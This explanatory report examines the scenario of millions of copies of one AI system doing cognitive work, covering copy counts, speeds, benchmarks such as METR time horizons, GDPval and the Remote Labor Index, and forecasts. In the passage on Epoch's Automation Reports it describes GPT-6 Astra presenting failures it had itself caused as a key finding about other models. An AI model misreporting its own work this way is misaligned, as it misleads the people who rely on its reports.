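# One AI System Copied at Scale: Jobs, Growth, Research and the Limits of Delay and Regulation

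## What is the scenario, and who has described it?

Several people who build or study artificial intelligence have described a future in which millions of copies of one AI system, working faster than people, do a large share of the thinking work that employers now pay people for. The idea has no agreed name, but one well-known phrase for it is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The copies would do cognitive tasks, meaning paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming or drafting a contract. Laying bricks and drawing blood are not cognitive tasks in this sense, though an AI system might direct the people or machines that do them.

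The full scenario has four parts. First, a single system does many kinds of work, whereas older software did one. Second, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, without training each one. Third, the copies read and write many times faster than people do. Fourth, they pool what they learn, so when one copy learns a trade, the rest know it too. The first three could arrive without the fourth, and not everyone who has described the scenario includes pooling.

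### One model, many copies

Suppose a wholesaler's books show that it owes its suppliers £40,000 more than their statements show. An accounts clerk might need two days to find out why. The manager gives the job to an AI system instead.

Most of the expense came months earlier, when an AI company trained the model. Training means running a vast amount of text, and then many practice tasks, through thousands of chips and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its answers improve. When training ends, the finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers.

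When the manager types the request, a data centre opens a session with that model. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. The copy receives the request as tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and writes its answer one token at a time. Running a trained model like this is called inference, and every token uses some computing power, or compute. Some of the tokens it writes form commands to open the ledger or search the mailbox for an invoice. Ordinary software carries out the commands and returns the results as more tokens, and the copy continues until it finds that one supplier renumbered its invoices in March and the clerk entered eleven of them twice. A copy that uses tools over many steps like this is called an AI agent.

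That same morning, ten thousand other firms can set copies of the same model to work on their own ledgers without training it again. If each copy does a clerk's two-day job in an hour, economists can count that hour as two days of human work and express all the copies together as a number of human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the running time needed to produce what one full-time person would, on tasks the AI can do.

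The clerk would remember what the renumbered invoices taught them and be quicker next month, but the copy's file of numbers is unchanged when the session closes. What the copy found out survives only if it left a note for a later copy, or if the AI company includes the record of the session in a later round of training. Gaining lasting skill from work after training has ended is called learning on the job, or continual learning, and the pooling part of the scenario depends on it.

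### Karnofsky's copies and Amodei's country

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. He imagined that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do from a computer. He wrote that whoever built it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the computing power used to train it.

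If training takes C operations and one copy uses r operations in a year, the compute used for training could run C/r copies for a year. C is much larger than r because a model in training works through far more material than any person meets in a lifetime. Karnofsky took his figures from a framework by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the compute such a system would need by comparison with biology. By his estimate, the copies would number over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

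Training uses up the money spent on it, so a developer who rented the chips would have to pay again to run copies of the system. The chips would still exist after training, and somebody would have shown that they could afford that many once. Karnofsky regarded several hundred million copies as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research how to run more copies per chip. His argument depended only on the number of copies, not on extra speed or intelligence.

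Amodei described a much more capable system, which he called "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It has every interface available to a person working remotely, such as text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It can work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs.

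The speed figure described AI systems that already existed in 2024. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. A person takes a minute or two to read a page and at least ten to type one, so both ratios fall between 10 and 100. He added that larger models tend to run slower and newer chips faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far. But these ratios cover only reading and writing. A copy may not finish a whole job that much faster, because the definition itself allows that slow software or the physical world may hold it back.

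Amodei argued that bottlenecks, slow or scarce steps that limit the whole result however fast the other steps become, would prevent such a system from transforming the world within days. He also rejected the idea that it would add very little. Cells take time to grow, and particle physicists are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of cleverness. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets limits too. He expected intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time, and his forecasts for science depend on how quickly that happens.

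Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition word for word in January and added a thought experiment. He asks what a national security adviser should make of a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears in about 2027. The numbers are loose. Amodei writes in one sentence that AI systems operate hundreds of times faster than people and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each human one. The 50 million is part of the thought experiment, not an estimate of how many copies anyone could run. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported the essay for *Fortune* under a headline that gave every AI cluster the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates.

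The early end of Amodei's forecast has also slipped by a year or more, a small miss for a claim of this size. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer. In January 2026 he put it as little as one to two years away. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between more computing power and more capable models, held for another year or two. Even so, in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that developers must slow down.

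Nothing in the definition requires the copies to pool what they learn. They cooperate, but as colleagues do, by passing messages.

### The exchange between Patel and Sutskever

Pooling is central to a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel's guest was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since started Safe Superintelligence. They had been discussing whether that company should build a superintelligent system directly, without first selling weaker products. Sutskever answered that even if it did, he would release the system gradually, and he then questioned what such a system would be.

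Sutskever objected to the term AGI, artificial general intelligence. He said people coined it in reaction to programs that could beat a chess champion and do nothing else. Then came pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and gets better at nearly everything. Together, the two ideas led people to imagine a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard, he argued, a human being is not an AGI, because people have a base of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He pictured releasing something closer to a brilliant, very eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and is sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

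Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and suggested that it would join an organisation much as a human worker does. Sutskever agreed with both points. Patel then described two ways such a system could far surpass people. It might become as good as its makers at AI research and use that skill to improve itself. Alternatively, copies of one model could each learn a different job in the economy, and the model could combine what they all learned. It could then do every job. Because people cannot merge their minds like this, the model would become, in Patel's word, "functionally" superintelligent, even with no improvement to its own software. Patel asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to lead to an intelligence explosion.

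Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely, but he gave considerations on both sides. If an AI could learn jobs quickly and there were many copies of it, there would be strong pressure to put them to work unless regulation stopped it, which he said might happen. But he also said that the world is very big and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries to set different rules and growth to be faster where the rules were friendlier, but he would not guess how fast.

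Patel returned to the merging a moment later and argued that it must be possible. He reasoned that humans show a thing can learn as well as a human, and digital computers show a thing can be copied and joined, so somebody only has to combine the two. As an argument about physics this is hard to fault, but Patel gave no method or date, and he didn't address the possibility that lessons from a million different jobs would interfere with each other when combined in one model. Sutskever similarly took people's ability to learn as proof that such learning is possible. He said he had ideas about how to achieve it but could not discuss them.

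The claim also depends on the word "functionally". A model that had learned every trade to the level of a good practitioner would combine the skills of all of them, but it would not beat the best surgeon at surgery or the best lawyer at law. Some problems are surely hard because nobody knows enough about several distant fields at the same time, and whether the model counts as superintelligent depends on how many such problems there are. The label matters less for the economic consequences, because a model could fill any desk job without being a genius at it.

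### Two neighbouring scenarios

Patel first mentioned, and then set aside, an older and more famous idea, in which a system improves its own software and uses each improvement to make the next. There, the decisive change could happen inside one laboratory before anybody outside had used the result. In the copying scenario, the model's ability could stay fixed for years, and the change would come from how many copies run and how many jobs they take.

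In practice the two are likely to mix, because AI research is largely cognitive work that the copies can do. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to determine the pace. By January 2026 Amodei was discussing the idea in the main text, writing that AI was already producing much of Anthropic's code and that one generation of models might be only a year or two from building the next by itself.

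The other similar scenario is a world of many specialised systems from many makers, with one firm's model reading X-rays and another's preparing tax returns. Each would need its own training, skill in one would not transfer to the others, and no single company would own them all. The difference matters most for control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, would amount to basically ten minds deciding almost everything, though his ranges allow anything from one to fifteen. Millions of copies with the same training may have the judgement and blind spots of one individual.

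The line between one system and many is blurry. Amodei's definition allows for several interacting models and for groups of copies with extra training in a speciality. The models would probably also come from more than one maker. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI. Realistically, "one system" means a handful of general models, each running in very large numbers.

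### What already exists

AI companies already serve their customers by running many copies of the same system, and only the supply of chips and the cost of running them limit the number of copies. AI systems also read and write faster than people, and did so before Amodei put a figure on their speed. This advantage shrinks wherever a copy has to wait for a delivery, an experiment or a reply from a person.

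AI models already have some of the breadth the scenario describes, and their range has grown quickly. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code used at the big AI companies, with similar gains in law, finance, translation and several sciences. He still described powerful AI as something to come. A long list of fields can mislead, because a model's abilities can be uneven. Sutskever told Patel in late 2025 that a model could excel on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when told about the second. He compared it to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and knows every technique, but who will probably do less well in a career than a classmate who practised for a hundred hours and had the knack.

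The idea that copies would pool what they learn is mostly an assumption. Copies can share notes, and a developer can train the next model on records of what earlier copies did, so something learned in one place eventually reaches every copy. But this is slow, and the developer decides what goes into the training. Patel described a model that learns from every job while its copies are still doing them, which requires a way of learning that Sutskever, in the same interview, treated as an unsolved research problem.

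## How much human cognitive work can one AI system already do?

The best AI systems of late 2026 match professionals on many short, well-specified desk tasks. They do much worse on whole freelance projects. By July 2026, the leading system could complete about one in six to a standard that a paying client would accept. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. These results are consistent because the tests cover different amounts of a job. The meaning of "a large share" of work also depends on what one counts.

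### Tasks, hours and wages

Suppose an adviser at an insurance broker has ten tasks and a forty-hour week. Eight are routine, such as logging claims, drafting renewal letters and matching payments to policies, and together take twenty hours. The other two, negotiating disputed claims and advising clients with unusual risks, take ten hours each. An AI system that takes over the routine work does 80% of the tasks, but those tasks fill only 50% of the hours. Its share is smaller still when measured by wages. If the broker could hire people for each task separately, at £15 an hour for the routine work and £45 for the rest, the AI would do £300 of work in a week worth £1,200, or 25%.

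The adviser still handles disputes and unusual clients, and someone has to check the AI's work. If checking takes four hours, the AI frees sixteen hours instead of twenty. The remaining work may also get harder, because an adviser who no longer logs claims may know less about the client when a dispute begins.

Researchers often count tasks because governments already keep lists of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI takes over narrow groups of tasks abruptly, like a wave, or improves on nearly all tasks at once, like a tide. The study drew more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and gathered over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. The results mostly fit the tide pattern. For the insurance adviser, AI would produce better drafts across the whole job and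 become good enough to take over one task after another.

The researchers chose text-based tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so their results cover only part of the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people can do roughly 35% of all tasks in the US remotely, by some measures. On that count, an AI that could do every cognitive task would still leave about two thirds of all tasks to people or robots.

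### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, and in most cases a program can check the result. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its usual form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

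1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Take a horizon of forty hours and, for illustration, a β of 1. The model then succeeds on 50% of forty-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks, but an employer who wanted 99% could only give it tasks of about 24 minutes. Epoch AI made the same point about a one-hour horizon, which can shrink more than tenfold when the user demands higher reliability.

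METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its evidence on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says that recent public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or just under eleven months at that pace.

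The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the human times for those are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

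A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples of human time do add fairly equal difficulty, so time horizons overstate early progress more than recent progress.

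It is less clear whether the trend carries over to work that no program can check. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, but found little evidence that progress was slower on somewhat more realistic tasks. In November METR included tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, links the gap to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. This training works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly tell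 whether an attempt succeeded. Nobody can quickly check the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

### Work that people grade

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a wider range of occupations, but each task is a single piece of work, such as a document or a set of slides. According to *GDPval* (2026), the conference paper on the test, the tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and represent the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same field compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and rank the AI's as better, as good or worse. In 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on 220 tasks, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported. By early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had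 matched the experts, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described the economic effects as muted.

The newest scores use a different scale. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval and ranks the models against each other, not against experts. Its *All evaluations* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, in which only the gap between two ratings has meaning. The ten-point gap between first and third means that Claude should win about 51 of 100 comparisons with Kimi. The top models are therefore almost level, but the ratings don't measure how far any of them has moved past the professionals.

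The Remote Labor Index tests AI on larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, collected 240 real projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth $144,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. An AI agent gets each project's brief and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

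When the index launched in late 2025, the best AI system completed 2.5% of its 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, or roughly 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the present rate is probably higher. But if the completed projects are mostly small ones, the AI's share of the 6,000 hours is lower than 16%.

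Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026). They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so they thought even a very high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession from start to finish.

In its Automation Reports, Epoch AI tried to get closer to real employment by testing models on 11 tasks from its own regular work, including graphic design, research planning and drafting short articles. Epoch's staff grade the results by hand, using the same rubric they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average.

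Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The models may also have met the easier items first, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to producing acceptable work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures, which its own set-up had caused, as a key finding about what the models could do. However, Epoch had to drop one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first try, and the staff now leave part of that work to AI.

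A second round on 17 November tested newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Epoch is one small research organisation with exacting taste in charts, so an employer with lower standards might already be satisfied.

### A diagnosis without a patient

AI far outperforms professionals on some difficult problems. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with access to reference materials were right 36% of the time.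 On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The gap is so large that the set-up probably can't fully explain it, though a generalist would normally refer many of the hardest patients to a specialist. But the cases are simulations in which somebody has already turned the patient into text. In a clinic, a doctor has to notice that the patient winces, or guess that a frightened teenager is leaving something out. A case written up for a journal also has an answer worth finding, while many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them, and the doctor has to decide when to stop testing. Diagnosis is also only one part of a doctor's work, which includes treatment, talking with the family and following up when the first drug fails. If we count tasks as in the insurance example, Microsoft's system may do one of the hardest tasks in the job better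 than doctors do and still leave them most of their hours of work.

### Where tests and jobs come apart

Most tests give a model a complete question, but work often involves requirements that nobody has spelled out. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple one. The designer had learned how much to leave out by working there, and nobody had written it down. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes the same pattern across the Automation Reports, with models reliable on well-defined tasks and weak on the open-ended parts.

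Tasks at work are also hard to separate from one another. Someone can answer a customer's email in five minutes if they remember the last complaint, know which promises the firm can keep and have heard that the warehouse is behind this week. A copy that sees only the email lacks this context. Employers can give it access to the files, but it then has to search thousands of documents, and some of what matters isn't written down. Epoch AI raised this objection to METR's early results, because METR's tasks mostly had clear end points and needed no outside context.

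Companies' internal data suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. That would put the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours, not a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that METR's were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on a general index of capability, so part of the gap may come from extrapolation error. Employees who know the code also need less time than outsiders, which makes the same task look shorter in a company's data. These two effects probably don't explain all of a 33-fold gap.

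If a job has ten steps and a copy gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time, unless it catches its own errors. People make errors too, but a good colleague will usually say when they don't know something. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis measures it with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026 that share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

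Suppose the insurance adviser's clients ask twenty questions about their policies that the model can't answer correctly. At a rate of 59%, it would give about twelve wrong answers and decline to answer the other eight, while at 4% it would give about one wrong answer. The rate doesn't measure a model's overall knowledge, and a copy at work could look up many of these facts. But a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so an adviser using the model with the 59% rate has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the AI saved. If a client loses a house because of a wrong answer, the client will sue the broker, and the broker can't discipline or retrain the copy as it could an employee.

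*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, which introduces CRUX, a project by 17 researchers, argues for testing AI on long, messy tasks in real settings, such as building and releasing a product or getting something done through a government bureaucracy. Such tests are slow to run and hard to repeat, and a few of them aren't enough to estimate what percentage of the world's work AI can do. But they can reveal failures that would not appear in neatly specified tasks.

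### Learning from practice

New employees often contribute little in their first month, but they improve because they remember what went wrong. Until the second half of 2026, tests showed little evidence that AI models could do the same. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether a model improves as it repeatedly plays a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. The models at that time struggled to learn from their own experience.

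Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that the best gains are almost as large as those of human players. These results came only months after Epoch launched the test, and they weaken the claim that current models can't learn from practice.

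Learning a board game over ten games is very different from learning a job over a year. The game's rules stay the same and every game ends with a result, whereas an adviser may wait months to hear whether a piece of advice was good. Because a released model normally doesn't change between sessions, its improvement presumably comes from notes or the record of earlier games. A thousand other copies could read those notes the same afternoon, but each copy would have to reread them every session, and the notes from a long enough career would exceed what a model can read at once. In 2025, Sutskever and Patel discussed a stronger ability, in which a model keeps what it learns as a lasting skill. Success at a board game doesn't establish that a model can do this.

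### What forecasters expected

Most people who forecast AI progress in this period underestimated it. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which fits the slip in Amodei's date for powerful AI.

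The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

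Cotra had a similar experience forecasting METR's time horizons. In January, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. November's figure was about a work week, which is close to the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

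Revenue, marks and time horizons are easy to measure, and they cover the kinds of work on which AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about ordinary office chores are newer, so they have been tested less. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked an AI agent to move a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's newsletter and website. It moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. Ho's article gave a 10% chance that an AI could do the whole chore, however slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

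## How many copies could run, how fast, and at what cost?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of the leading models at once. A year earlier, it had estimated that OpenAI alone could do the work of about 7 million people with the chips it then had. Different assumptions about what counts as one worker change that figure to 100,000 or 80 million.

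All of these estimates divide one quantity by another:

number of copies = compute available for inference / compute that one copy uses

Karnofsky's 2022 calculation also divided the computing power available to run copies by the amount each copy needs. The computing power available depends on how many chips exist, how many are busy with training, and how much of their theoretical speed they reach. The amount each copy needs depends on the size of the model, how fast the copy writes, and how much text it has to keep in memory. Converting copies into human-equivalent workers also requires an estimate of how much AI output matches a person's day of work, which is the least certain of these numbers.

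### Seven million workers at OpenAI

The October 2025 estimate starts with the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced each day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. In one, it used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's inference hardware was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch assumed the chips ran at only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed, because chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data. This gives about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives an estimate of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

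The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for use by businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

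People think at around 380 words a minute, so a worker's eight hours of thought is about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of 80 million workers.

That calculation assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens would do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. The number may be higher for other kinds of work, because GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

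An older method compares the chips' computing power with the brain's instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs nearly 10^20 in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 operations could run the equivalent of about 100,000 brains for a day.

| What counts as one worker's day | Amount | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
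| Eight one-hour software tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Eight one-hour software tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| A human brain running for 24 hours | about 10^20 operations | 100,000 |

The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. GPT-5 could write 240,000 tokens with a few hundred times fewer operations than a brain performs in eight hours, and on some tasks those tokens are good enough. So the brain figure is probably far too low for jobs that AI can already do. It would be more relevant if the jobs AI can't yet do needed much larger models.

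Epoch combined the two token-based methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Most of those tokens were already being used to answer ChatGPT users' questions, so OpenAI could not have put 7 million workers on other jobs without taking chips away from its customers.

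These numbers mean little without their units. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that all the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, nearly the same number as Epoch had found for one company. The essay argued that each works 10 to 100 times faster than a person on code and documents, so in those fields the 6.8 million could equal 68 to 680 million people.

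### Counting from memory chips

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives the newer estimate, which is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Every leading AI chip needs this memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and a shortage of it limits how many chips can be made. Li and Bye took projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, manufacturers could build with them. They then multiplied the result by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time, where an agent is a single session that never stops.

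The number of agents that could run depends heavily on the model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 it is 30 to 60 million, according to Epoch AI's summary of the research, and across the leading models it reaches 170 million. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Switching from Fable 5 to DeepSeek multiplies the number of agents by 30 to 60, a bigger increase than two years of chip growth would bring even at the very fast recent pace. However, DeepSeek fails at more of the difficult work.

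Li and Bye compared agents with employees by counting hours. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so one agent running day and night equals the hours of 168/40 = 4.2 employees. About 33 million agents would equal the hours of 140 million full-time employees, more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The hours of 170 million agents would equal those of just over 700 million employees, and the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would equal the hours of 8 billion, about one for every person alive.

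These totals assume that every chip runs agents. But AI companies need many of their chips to train new models and run experiments, and Epoch AI has found that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If a fifth of the hardware ran agents for paying customers, 6 to 34 million agents would work as many hours as about 30 to 140 million employees.

We also can't tell from hours alone whether a million copies would produce as much as a million workers. A copy may finish a day's work in one hour, or spend the hour on a wrong approach that someone has to undo. Running copies overnight is only useful if somebody has left them enough work, and in an office where each task needs a manager's approval, most would be idle by the evening.

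The estimate of 7 million workers measures the output of one company's inference chips in 2025. The estimate of hundreds of millions measures time instead and covers three years of worldwide chip production, so the difference between the two is not a year's growth.

### How fast each copy runs

In spring 2026 the leading models wrote 30 to 60 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person who types 50 words a minute produces about one token a second, so the models wrote roughly 30 to 50 times as fast as a typist. They read even faster, because a chip can process all of a document's tokens together but has to write new tokens one at a time.

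The models' speed advantage is much smaller for thinking than for reading and typing. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks at about eight tokens a second, and the models were only four to seven times as fast. They also tend to need more tokens than a person does. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, generating them in sequence would take between half an hour and five and a half hours. Real sessions can be quicker, since several copies may share the task. Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed is fair for reading and typing but overstates how quickly a single copy reasons through a problem.

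An agent may have no advantage over people when it has to work through ordinary desktop software. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of clicking and typing in real programs, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and the model took longer over each step as the session went on. An agent would get through the clerk's ledger from the first section much faster by querying the accounts as a database than by opening each invoice from a menu.

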